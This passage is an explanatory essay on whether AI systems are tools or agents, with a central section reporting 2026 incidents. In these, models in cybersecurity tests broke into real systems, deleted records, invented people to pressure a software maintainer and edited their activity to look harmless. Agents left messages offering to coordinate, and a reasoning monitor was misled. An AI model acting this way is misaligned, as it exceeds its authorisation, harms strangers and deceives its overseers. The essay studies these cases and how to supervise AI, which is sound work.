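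Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose newsletter reported the geometry proof, endorses Drexler's emphasis on institutions in the same issue. While hiking, Clark had agents read thousands of papers, and came back to finished reports that would each have taken a week to do by hand. Clark can estimate that after reading and summarising research every week for almost a decade. A newcomer given the same reports would have much less idea of whether they were good. Clark also plans to add "lieutenant agents" that assign work overnight, which would pass some of the commissioning to the machines. Clark writes of managing a "fleet of minds", so even a reader who finds Drexler's argument sensible evidently finds it easy to describe AI systems as beings.

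Directors also need to know which workers they can leave unsupervised. A payment program that pays 99 invoices correctly and sends the hundredth payment to a thief is 99% accurate, but it still needs supervision. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that Kapoor, Narayanan and other researchers want developers to measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

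Drexler's remedy for an inexpert director is more AI, in the form of advisers that point out problems and clarify trade-offs. This would help the owner who had never considered altered bank details, but the owner then has to judge the advisers. Training an adviser to predict the outcome of each option doesn't reward it for favouring any of them, whereas training it on whether clients accept its advice rewards persuasion. Drexler warned in 2019 that competition may favour the persuasive kind, and an owner who can't tell the payment plans apart is unlikely to notice which kind the firm has bought.

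## The view that AI systems are intelligent agents

People who regard AI systems as intelligent agents are not surprised that Google's agents appeared to cheat. They hold that a system that reaches goals across many kinds of problem is intelligent, and that anyone who looks only at what it produces will miss much of what it does. Either claim could be true without the other, and the evidence for the second is much stronger.

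### Defining intelligence by what a system can do

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, gave an influential definition of general intelligence in their 1975 Turing Award lecture. A system shows general intelligence if, in any real situation, it acts in ways that suit its ends and adapts to the demands of its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity. They took the range of human action as the standard. Philosophers call such a definition functional because it identifies a thing by what it does. A plastic valve that keeps blood flowing the right way is a heart valve, and by the same reasoning a machine that does what intelligence does is intelligent, even without neurons, a body or a childhood.

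The bookkeeper's coding tool fits this definition fairly well. It changed its approach twice when its test runs went wrong, and the same model might also value a furniture company. A chess program does not fit, because it can only play chess. The definition therefore excludes the machines that led Chollet to separate skill from intelligence. Newell and Simon did not ask how a system acquired its abilities, though, and Chollet would still want to know how much of the model's range came from its training.

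They also proposed that, to meet the definition, a system needs machinery that stores and rearranges symbols according to rules. Language models compute with long lists of numbers, so it is open to dispute whether they have this machinery. But the definition doesn't depend on the proposal.

The phrase "its ends" causes more difficulty. A sceptic can say that the tool had no ends of its own, since it was the bookkeeper who wanted the duplicates found. A defender can answer that an employee also works towards goals that somebody else set, and is no less intelligent for it, although the employee has other goals too and can resign. The functional argument can't settle whether goals set by somebody else are enough, because that depends on the definition people choose.

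One can reason this way about a single ability without crediting a machine with a mind. Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) do so for creativity in *Creativity Reconsidered*. Many theorists think that creativity requires conscious intention. The philosopher Berys Gaut supports them with the case of someone who knocks over some paints, which happen to land on a canvas as a beautiful and original picture. Nobody would call that person creative. Pearson and colleagues argue that this is because the person lacks an ability, meaning an internal organisation that could also produce new, valuable and surprising things in other circumstances. They think generative AI has that ability but no conscious intentions. They also found that books and news articles increasingly use the phrase "creative AI", though this is evidence about how people talk, and some of those writers may have been denying that creative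 AI exists.

### From answering to believing

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" (quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, 2026), which can know, believe, desire and wonder. They call this the Whole Hog Thesis.

Cappelen and Dever start from things anyone can observe, such as ChatGPT answering questions and making suggestions, rather than from a definition of intelligence. They then argue from one mental capacity to the next. Someone who answers a question correctly and reliably knows the answer, and someone who knows it believes it. Someone who acts on a belief does so to bring something about, and so has intentions and desires. An opponent has to identify which of these steps fails for a machine.

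Saying that an AI system "only predicts the next word" does not show that it lacks intelligence. A low-level description can be true without making a higher-level one false, just as people can think even though their brains only pass electrical and chemical signals. Cappelen and Dever respond to complaints about invented facts and bad planning by pointing out that people also misremember and plan badly. When a critic names something the system lacks, such as a body, they ask whether intelligence requires it and whether the critic would apply the same test to every human being.

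Bender and Inie would reject the first step, since they object even to saying that AI answers questions. Someone who accepts that step can still doubt the later ones, because people learned these connections from other people, who have knowledge, beliefs and desires together. Drexler argued that learning and ability, which go together in people, can be separate in machines, and perhaps the same is true of answering and desiring. The chain therefore gives a reason to expect a chatbot to have beliefs and desires, but falls short of proving that it does. Cappelen and Dever also leave consciousness out of their argument, so accepting all of it doesn't settle whether ChatGPT feels anything.

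### Tools that advise and agents that act

People who disagree about all of this can still agree that some systems only give advice while others act on it. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, assessed a charity concerned with the dangers of very capable AI. The institute expected such an AI to pursue some goal of its own, and wanted to find a way to give it a harmless one. Karnofsky objected that most software doesn't work like that. Google Maps, for example, is far better than its users at planning routes. It scores the possible routes and displays the best one, but the driver decides whether to follow it, and it has no goal that tricking the driver would serve.

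Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as one of instructions. Both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then shows the user that action and explains it, including the likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries it out. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can choose which kind to build. Karnofsky thought that even the most advanced AI could be a tool, and that it would be extremely useful and much safer than an agent.

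He had considered the objection that people in a race for power would build agents anyway. He answered that anyone reckless enough to do that would be unlikely to apply a theory of harmless goals, so the remedy was security measures against launching unsafe agents. He also conceded that people might let a tool collect data by itself, without reviewing particular steps once those steps had proved to work, which is roughly how a cautious firm might end up with an agent.

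The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that tools of this kind will lose out. Part of the argument is economic, and rests on a rule from computing called Amdahl's law. If a person's review takes up a share *h* of the time a job needs, and a machine does the rest *s* times faster than before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

This can never exceed 1/*h*, however large *s* becomes. Suppose the small firm's weekly payments take an hour, half of it spent on the owner's review. Even an infinitely fast payment system could then only double the firm's speed, and as the system gets faster, the owner's review takes up a larger share of the remaining time. Gwern adds that people seldom want advice for its own sake. A driver, for example, wants to reach a destination and uses directions as a substitute for being taken there.

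The rest of Gwern's argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose what to read, which experiment to run and how long to keep computing will learn more from the same effort than one that cannot. An agent can also behave as a tool by only communicating, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool if it can learn when not to act. This argument is about ability and does not show that anyone can find the best agent or control it. Language models also get much of their ability from predicting text, before they take any action. But the invoice program improved because the coding tool could run it and read the errors, which is the kind of benefit Gwern had in mind.

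A tool that only advises can cause trouble too. Gwern points out that the tool's summary may leave out a drawback that matters to people, and that users check less as they come to trust it more. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post on the same debate, adds that a tool asked for the most economical plan may well recommend putting itself in charge, because it is the most capable resource its owner has.

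Gwern has turned out to be right about the market. Companies are trying to make their systems agentic because their users want it and it makes business sense, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?* from If Anyone Builds It. Karnofsky was right that a separate tool mode is possible, and an investor can still ask for only a valuation. But the research tool that prepares the valuation now searches the web and chooses its own next step.

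Drexler never denied that agents would be built. In a passage quoted in the comment *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he says of worries about agents that "their importance is assumed, not debated". He answers the economic argument by saying that a firm can automate bounded jobs and get most of the speed without handing everything to a single agent with an open-ended goal. The comment objects that anyone with well-behaved components can easily assemble a badly behaved agent from them, but concedes that every approach to safety faces this danger.

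### An AI that explains the world without acting in it

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has tried to revive the idea of non-agentic AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and several colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One generates theories to explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. The answers come with probabilities, so they can reflect uncertainty when several theories fit the data. Developers would train the system to explain the world, not to please people or bring about results.

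Such a system could help researchers, but Bengio also wants to use it as a safeguard on other AI. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit people had set. The proposal allows for Gwern's point that there will be agents. People would still have to specify what counts as harm and how much risk they will tolerate.

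The 2025 paper presents a research plan, and in June of that year Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to pursue it. Commercial developers have kept building agents. The separation between prediction and action would also need protecting. Karnofsky's instructions for a tool and for an agent differ only in the second line, and anyone could turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would work best and carrying out the answer.

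### What models did to real systems in 2026

The debate about agents gained some evidence in the summer of 2026. Developers and governments test whether models could help with cyberattacks by giving them an exercise called capture the flag, in which the model must retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice network. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during such tests. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident and searched about 481 million transcripts without finding another as serious.

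The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. None of the prompts specified which systems were part of the exercise.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package, which 15 systems installed, and went on to enter a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
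| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company whose name resembled that of the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Accepted that the company was real, and assumed it was part of the exercise |
| An internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated parties | Took the internet for a replica, and stopped when it recognised the mistake |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it failed to abort its task | Anthropic has studied this case less closely |

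A more serious case occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff ran one exercise 122 times with seven models. They had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the developers' safety filters to find the limits of what the models could do. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the Mythos 5 cases at nine runs out of 43.

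In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. Anthropic had found no attempt at concealment and no cooperation between agents in its own four incidents, but AISI found something close to both. After someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. An agent in the same set of tests also left messages offering to work with others, which later agents found and used.

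Anthropic first explained its incidents by saying that Claude had believed the targets were simulated. In September the company withdrew this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's statements. It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness, a readiness to pursue the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic's staff reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

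AISI's researchers ran a similar experiment. An agent on a long job periodically summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) altered that summary, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either asked Mythos 5 about the situation or let it continue the task with simulated tools, so that it could hurt nobody. When asked, the model answered more often than not, after about four additions, that an attack would do harm and was out of bounds. When it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added an explicit instruction not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

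To find out how common this was, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. However, GPT-6 Astra usually stated in its reasoning, correctly, that the results it was getting were fabricated. The newer Claude models often suspected that someone was testing their behaviour, so their lower rates may reflect good conduct or only that suspicion. The findings also all concern cybersecurity exercises, where the model's assigned job is to break into systems.

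The incidents pose a problem for Drexler's claim that a bounded job gives a system little use for extra resources. Agents asked to retrieve one piece of data, a clearly defined goal, acquired accounts, passwords and false identities in pursuit of it. Drexler could fairly reply that the job had an endpoint but no real limits, because nobody had said what was forbidden. AISI also found that some of its prompts had wrongly implied that the exercise had no legitimate solution. But some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve it properly. This suggests that something other than the agent doing a job needs to enforce the job's limits.

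### What a check of the result would have missed

The finished product of these exercises is a short string of characters. Anyone who inspected only the string would have learned whether it was right, wrong or missing, but not about the harmful package, the deleted records or the invented people. A correct string would have looked the same whether or not the agent got it honestly. AISI discovered its incident because its security team, using general monitoring that was not designed for the exercise, noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. The 2026 incidents are real cases of the problem in the earlier imagined example, where an agent wrote a flawless invoice program but deleted old files along the way. In the real cases, the risk fell on strangers.

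Neither asking the system nor reading its reasoning would have been a reliable substitute. Mythos 5 often condemned an attack when questioned and carried it out when working. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated statements that nothing was real misled the monitor as well. But in another experiment, Anthropic staff took the information that had come back to Mythos 5 during the incident and showed it, piece by piece, to fresh copies of the same model with no task to finish. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. A reviewer may therefore be useful even if it is the same model as the worker, provided that it sees the evidence without the worker's account of it. This supports Drexler's separation of roles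 and Bengio's plan for a guard with no stake in the outcome.

Someone who holds the product view could widen the meaning of "product" to include everything an agent changes. The bookkeeper would then receive the program and a full list of the files, accounts and messages that the tool had touched. Asking for this list is sensible, but it means conceding the argument from agency, because the bookkeeper could not tell from the program alone whether the list was complete.

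It is less clear how much the incidents reveal about intelligence. Järviniemi and colleagues describe Mythos 5's conduct as a form of "motivated reasoning", since all the invalid justifications they counted favoured continuing. They suspect the motive was to complete the assigned task, but say this is hard to analyse. Floridi could read the whole record as agency without intelligence, and Cappelen and Dever could read it as an agent deceiving itself, but the maintainer had the same problem on both readings.

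### Supervising what the system does

If an AI system is an agent, people have to supervise its conduct as well as its results. After the incident, AISI began restricting internet access in its exercises, building monitoring that can flag or block an action as it happens, and designing tests on the assumption that a model may try to go beyond what it is authorised to do. It acknowledged that several attempts had failed only narrowly, and because a person was alert. In a later post, AISI (2026) explains that this matters outside laboratories because people increasingly leave models to carry out long tasks unsupervised.

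Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody tells Claude to attack anything. It also found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. The bookkeeper therefore has little reason to fear that an invoice program will lead to a break-in. A more realistic worry is a milder version of the same fault, such as a tool that looks for a way round the lock on a folder it cannot open. Letting the tool work only on copies, as in the payment project, would prevent most of the damage.

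### Whether people owe AI systems anything

Some people who accept that AI systems are agents also think these systems may soon have interests that count morally. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious, or will be agents in a strong enough sense to have such interests. It does not claim that any system already meets either condition. It asks companies to acknowledge the question, look for evidence and prepare policies. Anthropic took a small step of this kind in 2025 by letting some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, though it said it was highly uncertain whether the models have any moral status.

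Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, opposes building AI that seems to be a person. In an August 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, he argues that developers could soon combine fluent language, long memory, a personality and apparent goals into a system that seems conscious. He sees no evidence that present systems are conscious. He fears that many people will believe such systems are, become attached to them and campaign for AI rights and even citizenship, at the expense of people and other beings whose claims are not in doubt. He wants companies to build useful assistants that present themselves only as AI and do not claim to have feelings or to suffer.

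This is good advice about design, especially for products that lonely people will talk to every day. But it can't show that no system has interests, because a model trained not to mention feelings won't mention them whether or not it has them. Training a model to claim feelings would make its words just as uninformative. The advice also doesn't address conduct, since an agent with no personality can still delete a stranger's records.

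The possible duties also differ greatly in how much people would give up by accepting them. Letting a model leave an abusive conversation would sacrifice almost nothing, even if the model turned out to have no interests. A duty not to switch systems off would weaken supervision, which depends on being able to stop them. In July, for example, AISI's staff ended every run of the exercise within an hour of the alert.

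## Whether intelligent work proves an intelligent producer

### Turing's test and Block's table

Cappelen and Dever argue from what anyone can observe ChatGPT doing. The mathematician Alan Turing also relied on observable behaviour in 1950, when he proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine, and tries to tell which is which. A machine does well if judges often pick it as the person. Language models can now do this. Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, cite a 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time.

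The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that a machine with no more intelligence than a toaster could pass a test of typed conversation. Suppose the test lasts an hour, and programmers have stored every possible hour-long conversation in which one side's replies all make sense. Each time the judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and sends the reply that comes next. It could discuss a furniture maker's debts as sensibly as an accountant, because the programmers thought of those replies in advance.

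If intelligence were simply the ability to reply sensibly, Block's machine would have it. Anyone who thinks the machine isn't intelligent must accept that sensible replies, however many a judge sees, don't logically guarantee an intelligent producer. How the machine arrives at its replies matters too.

The table would be too large to exist, though. If the judge could choose from only 1,000 sensible messages at each turn, a large underestimate, then 30 turns would require replies for about 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, different conversations. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's argument still stands, because a definition of intelligence has to cover any conceivable machine, but we can rule out a complete table in any real system without looking inside. A language model with 176 billion parameters is vastly smaller than such a table, so it can produce its replies only by exploiting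 regularities in language and in the world that people write about. Block's machine doesn't exploit such regularities, whether or not doing so counts as intelligence.

A real system can still store some of its answers, as a lookup table does. Thousands of programmers have written software that finds duplicate invoices, and a model may reproduce some of it almost from memory. The investor's valuation would be harder to look up because it starts from one company's latest accounts, although much of its wording could be stock. A product is therefore better evidence of an intelligent producer when nothing close to it existed before.

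### Same outputs, different methods

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished two ways a computer model can match a mind. A model is weakly equivalent to a mind if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, which is all that Turing's game tests for. It is strongly equivalent if it also follows the same step-by-step procedure and uses the same basic operations.

For example, one program might find duplicate invoices by comparing every invoice with every other, while another sorts them by supplier and number, then compares only neighbours. Both flag the same duplicates, so they are weakly equivalent, but they follow different procedures.

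An outsider could still tell the two programs apart by timing them. The first makes 499,500 comparisons for 1,000 invoices and 1,999,000 for 2,000, so doubling the list roughly quadruples its work, while the second program's work only slightly more than doubles. Psychologists also use timing to study people. The further one of two shapes has been turned, the longer people take to judge whether the shapes match, which suggests that they rotate a shape in their heads. Researchers can therefore learn something about a process from the outside if they observe more than the final answer.

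### Intelligence as trying, failing and revising

Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, go further than Block and claim that intelligence consists of the process. A finished proof or painting is only a trace of the abandoned attempts behind it. Language models learn mostly from such traces, because people seldom record their failures. Richardson and colleagues argue that adding more finished work to the training data can't supply the missing process.

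They consider Pylyshyn's standard too demanding for comparing brains with computers, since the two will never share an algorithm and don't need to. They rename it "hard equivalence" and use "strong equivalence" for something looser. On their definition, two systems are strongly equivalent to the extent that they share seven features of process, even if each realises them in its own way. They also assess nine kinds of AI system against these features. Their verdict on coding agents, the kind of system that the bookkeeper used, is mixed:

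| Feature | What it involves | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Generative trial and revision | Making many attempts and improving them through failure | Carry it out |
| Temporal extension | Returning to the material later and building on earlier attempts | Only display it |
| Engagement with uncertainty | Tolerating not knowing, and noticing when a question is badly posed | Only display it |
| Feedback with the medium | Letting the material change the course of the work | Carry it out |
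| Value-laden framing | Deciding which problems are worth solving and which moves look promising | Lack it |
| Social and dialogical accountability | Answering to other people and their objections | Lack it |
| Formative dimension | Becoming a different practitioner through the work | Only display it |

"Display" means that the output makes a feature seem present when it isn't. For example, an agent that keeps a file of past jobs seems to learn from experience. Richardson and colleagues say that the agent is only looking things up unless its past work changes how it approaches the next problem. None of the nine kinds of system frames its own problem. Systems that automate research come closest, but they use criteria fixed in advance to rank hypotheses within an objective that a person gave them.

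The standard also applies to nonhumans. Honeybees choosing a nest site send out scouts, advertise what they find and signal one another to stop promoting rival sites, so the swarm commits to a site only as evidence builds up. A slime mould, a single cell with no nervous system, avoids places it has already explored by sensing the slime it left there. Richardson and colleagues see the same cycle of trial, resistance and revision in both.

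Their account of the slime mould makes their treatment of AI harder to defend. They credit the slime mould with a memory stored in its environment and list foraging trails as a biological example of temporal extension, but they don't credit an agent with temporal extension if it relies on notes it reads back. They could reply that a trail is part of an ant colony, whereas a file is separate from the agent. But under Sun and colleagues' definition, a database that an AI system draws on is part of the system.

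It is also hard to distinguish revising a plan from reframing a problem. Richardson and colleagues hold that a coding agent whose test fails changes its plan but not its understanding of the task. When the invoice program flagged every rent payment, the system stopped treating payments as duplicates just because their amounts were equal. One could call that change a new plan or a better understanding of what a duplicate is.

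They propose to settle such questions with "process audits", which give people and machines the same tasks and score how they work on the seven features, not the answers they reach. They describe four probes, each of which the investor could adapt:

- Pose a question without enough information to answer it, such as a valuation with no accounts, and see whether the system says so.
- Introduce new information partway through, such as the loss of the furniture maker's largest customer, and see whether the system changes its approach.
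- Dispute the answer, and see whether the system addresses the objection or simply gives in.
- Return to a related problem in a later session with the system's notes removed, and see whether anything it learned has survived.

A system could give a worse answer than its rival and still score higher on an audit of its process. This is a problem for anyone who wants a single ranking of intelligence, because an expert who sees the right answer at once would show very little process. It is less of a problem when choosing a system for unfamiliar work.

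The paper is theoretical: Richardson and colleagues collected no data and judge agents from other people's studies. They predict that a system designed to carry out a feature will do better on the matching audit, and that a higher benchmark score with no change in audit scores would mean better output without better process. They also disclose that they used AI tools to help write the paper, and note that readers can't tell from the text alone what work went into it. A clear theoretical paper used to be some evidence that its authors had thought hard, and they say AI has weakened that evidence.

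### A model trained on ten million human choices

Centaur is a language model built to imitate people in psychology experiments. Its developers further trained Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on more than ten million choices that people made in about 160 experiments. Centaur often predicts people's choices better than models that psychologists designed for a single task.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives figures for one such task, in which people learn which of several options tends to pay. Models are scored by the average negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the choice a person made, so lower is better. Centaur scores 0.51 and the specialised model 0.588, or typical probabilities of about 60% and 56%. But people can hold only three or four items in working memory, and their memories fade, whereas Centaur's memory has no such limit and doesn't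 decay. Richardson and colleagues add that Centaur often still predicts people's choices when researchers remove the instructions or make them misleading, which suggests that it doesn't use what the instructions mean.

To measure process directly, Rmus and colleagues gave 30 short tasks to 97 people and three AI agents. The agents were built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each went through the whole set 50 times. The tasks tested memory, perception, planning and decisions, and most came from classic experiments. For each task, the researchers recorded the result and several measures of how the participant reached it. In a card game, for instance, they counted how often a player stayed with a deck after winning and left it after losing.

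On 13 of the tasks, the agents' results were statistically indistinguishable from people's. For each task, the researchers trained a program to tell human sessions from agent sessions. They scored it by the chance that it would rank a random human session as more human than a random agent session, so guessing would score 0.5. On those 13 tasks, the programs averaged 0.55 using results alone and 0.88 using the process measures. In a test that asked users to pick out the squares of an image containing a certain object, people and agents did equally well but clicked the squares in different patterns.

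Centaur works only with text, so the researchers compared it with the agents on three tasks. On average, Centaur's process measures differed from people's by 0.44 standard deviations, while the agents' differed by 1.07 to 1.65. A program trained to detect machines classified Centaur as human in 44% of sessions, compared with 20% or less for the agents.

Rmus and colleagues then trained other models to match the process measures themselves. These models passed as human in 66% of sessions on average, and the largest in 90.5%. On a task the models had not trained on, the average fell to 20%.

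So a measure of process is also a measure of behaviour, which developers can train a model to imitate. A big enough version of Block's table could include the right pattern of clicks. Changing the task exposed the imitating models, just as a partial table fails when someone asks for something that isn't in it.

The study gives good evidence that these agents worked differently from people, but that doesn't mean they worked less intelligently. Three of the four authors work at a company called Proof of Human, and any difference between humans and machines is enough to tell them apart, even one unrelated to intelligence. Some of the differences may also come from the setup, in which the agents received a screenshot at each step and sent back one action. The agents date from 2025, and newer ones might behave differently.

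According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell regards AI as an "alien intelligence" with non-human mechanisms, and wants researchers to study it with methods that psychologists developed for babies and animals. Babies and animals, like AI systems, may solve a problem differently from adult humans.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

Chollet's distinction between skill and the ability to learn suggests another test, which doesn't require a system to resemble people. In simplified form, his 2019 measure is

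efficiency of learning = skill gained on unfamiliar tasks / (built-in knowledge + practice)

A chess program that relies on its programmers' knowledge of chess scores low, as does a model that has practised on millions of similar examples, because the measure divides skill by prior knowledge and practice. In *AI is cognitive automation, not cognitive autonomy*, an essay from several years ago, Chollet compared AI to an animated cartoon. However realistic it looks, a cartoon shows only the scenes that somebody planned, whereas a living thing adapts when the future turns out differently. He held at the time that AI couldn't adapt to situations its creators hadn't prepared it for.

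Chollet's ARC-AGI-3 test, launched in March 2026, tries to measure such adaptation. It consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares, with no stated rules or goal. A player has to try actions, work out what they do and guess what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people needed when they first played. At the launch, all the leading models scored below 1%. According to The Decoder, Chollet's view at the time was that either general AI is possible and will eventually solve the games, or AI is an automation tool that will need human help with every new task.

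In May, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, examined how the models failed in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, using 160 recorded games and the reasoning that went with them. A model often identified the effect of a single action but was wrong about how the game worked. Sometimes it dropped a correct idea or kept a wrong one.

Scores then rose very quickly. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, gives the figures for March and early July, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the next. The November figures come from ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

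| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Developer's own setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | 0.5% | – |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the developer's setup, the software also preserves the model's earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condenses it when it grows too long. These two changes tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores with no change to the model, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. This raised scores on the public games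 to about 99%, again without retraining. The ability to learn a game therefore belongs to the whole system, and a score for "the model" partly measures the software around it.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in the developer's setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The human figures come from about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines even after machines could finish the games.

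This is strong evidence against the cartoon comparison. Nobody prepared the system for each game the way animators plan a cartoon's scenes, and it adapted faster than people did. Engineers did design the software that made near-perfect scores possible, and someone who thinks of AI as an automation tool could point to that. But Fable 5.2 reached 81% in the standard setup, which offers no help with any particular game.

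A better objection is that the denominator of Chollet's fraction includes practice within a game but leaves out what a model absorbed during training, which is far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. People also bring years of experience to a new game, so it's hard to compare people and models fairly.

ARC Prize doesn't call Astra a general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Faisal reports that ARC Prize's next test, planned for early 2027, will require new ideas. A high score also doesn't show that a model can do a job well. The two models that lead Epoch AI's index of capabilities were among the six that Hong found below the group's standard on its own work.

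### Why written reasoning may be another product

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but inspecting this text may not reveal how the model reached its answer. A model produces it in the same way as any other text, one probable word after another. It can be a plausible account of how somebody might reach the answer even when something else determined it.

Suppose the investor mentions in passing that the owner wants £4 million for the furniture maker. The system's reasoning covers profits and comparable firms, and its estimate is £3.9 million. The investor then repeats the request without the asking price, and the estimate drops to £3.1 million. If repeated runs show the same gap, the asking price influenced the estimate even though it appeared nowhere in the reasoning.

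Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. In their review of the research, Richardson and colleagues say that written reasoning is often unfaithful, and that larger models can be less faithful than smaller ones. Debates between similar AI agents can mislead in the same way. On average, the exchanges don't shift the agents' beliefs, so a debate adds little to a majority vote.

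However, when a problem is too hard for a model to solve without written intermediate steps, its answer depends on those steps, and it is difficult for the model to hide what it is doing from a monitor that reads them. Even then, the steps may not include everything that affected the answer. If developers reward or penalise the reasoning itself during training, a model can learn to keep misbehaviour out of the text while continuing to misbehave.

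ARC-AGI-3 shows both possibilities. In the standard setup, Astra kept notes in a compact code of its own, such as "retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for two planned moves. Its later moves depended on these notes because they were all it carried forward. In the developer's setup, Astra did far better, but ARC Prize couldn't see the reasoning that passed from one move to the next.

A log of actions is more reliable than an explanation because it shows what the system did, including anything the explanation leaves out. The investor could check which files the research tool opened and in what order. If it never opened the furniture maker's accounts, its paragraph on their quality is not based on them.

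### Search, revision and discovery

Defenders of machine intelligence can reply that the process account describes older systems. A model that answered in one pass might have had little or no process, but agents now try things, fail and revise. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that test ideas about a game with short bursts of actions, then record confirmed rules and discarded hypotheses in files. They scored 75.6% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard using an open model on a single graphics card, with no internet access and no training on the test games.

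Richardson and colleagues already accept part of this, since they credit coding agents with trial, revision and feedback. They would call Frieder's files notes and say that the games' designers framed the problem. But a player of these games has to work out the goal, which is at least a small part of framing. Deciding whether a game is worth playing is a separate task, and nobody asked the agents to do it.

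The other reply is that nobody can look up a discovery. The mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 weren't in any table, because nobody had written them, so the systems don't only retrieve stored answers. This doesn't prove that they think, because processes that don't think can also produce new things. Evolution produced wings by blind variation and selection, and a fast enough computer might find a proof by trying enormous numbers of combinations.

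The action counts make blind search a less likely explanation for Astra's game results. Astra used half as many actions as a person, while a player pressing keys at random would need far more. It could still have searched through many possible moves before making one, and it did build search programs in an experiment that let it write code. But searching through imagined moves helps only if the imagined game behaves like the real one, and Astra had to infer the rules from a few observations. Under Chollet's definition, inferring rules this way is a limited kind of intelligence. Floridi could still say that the system handles patterns without grasping what they mean, and a game score could not disprove that.

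### Decisions that depend on the process

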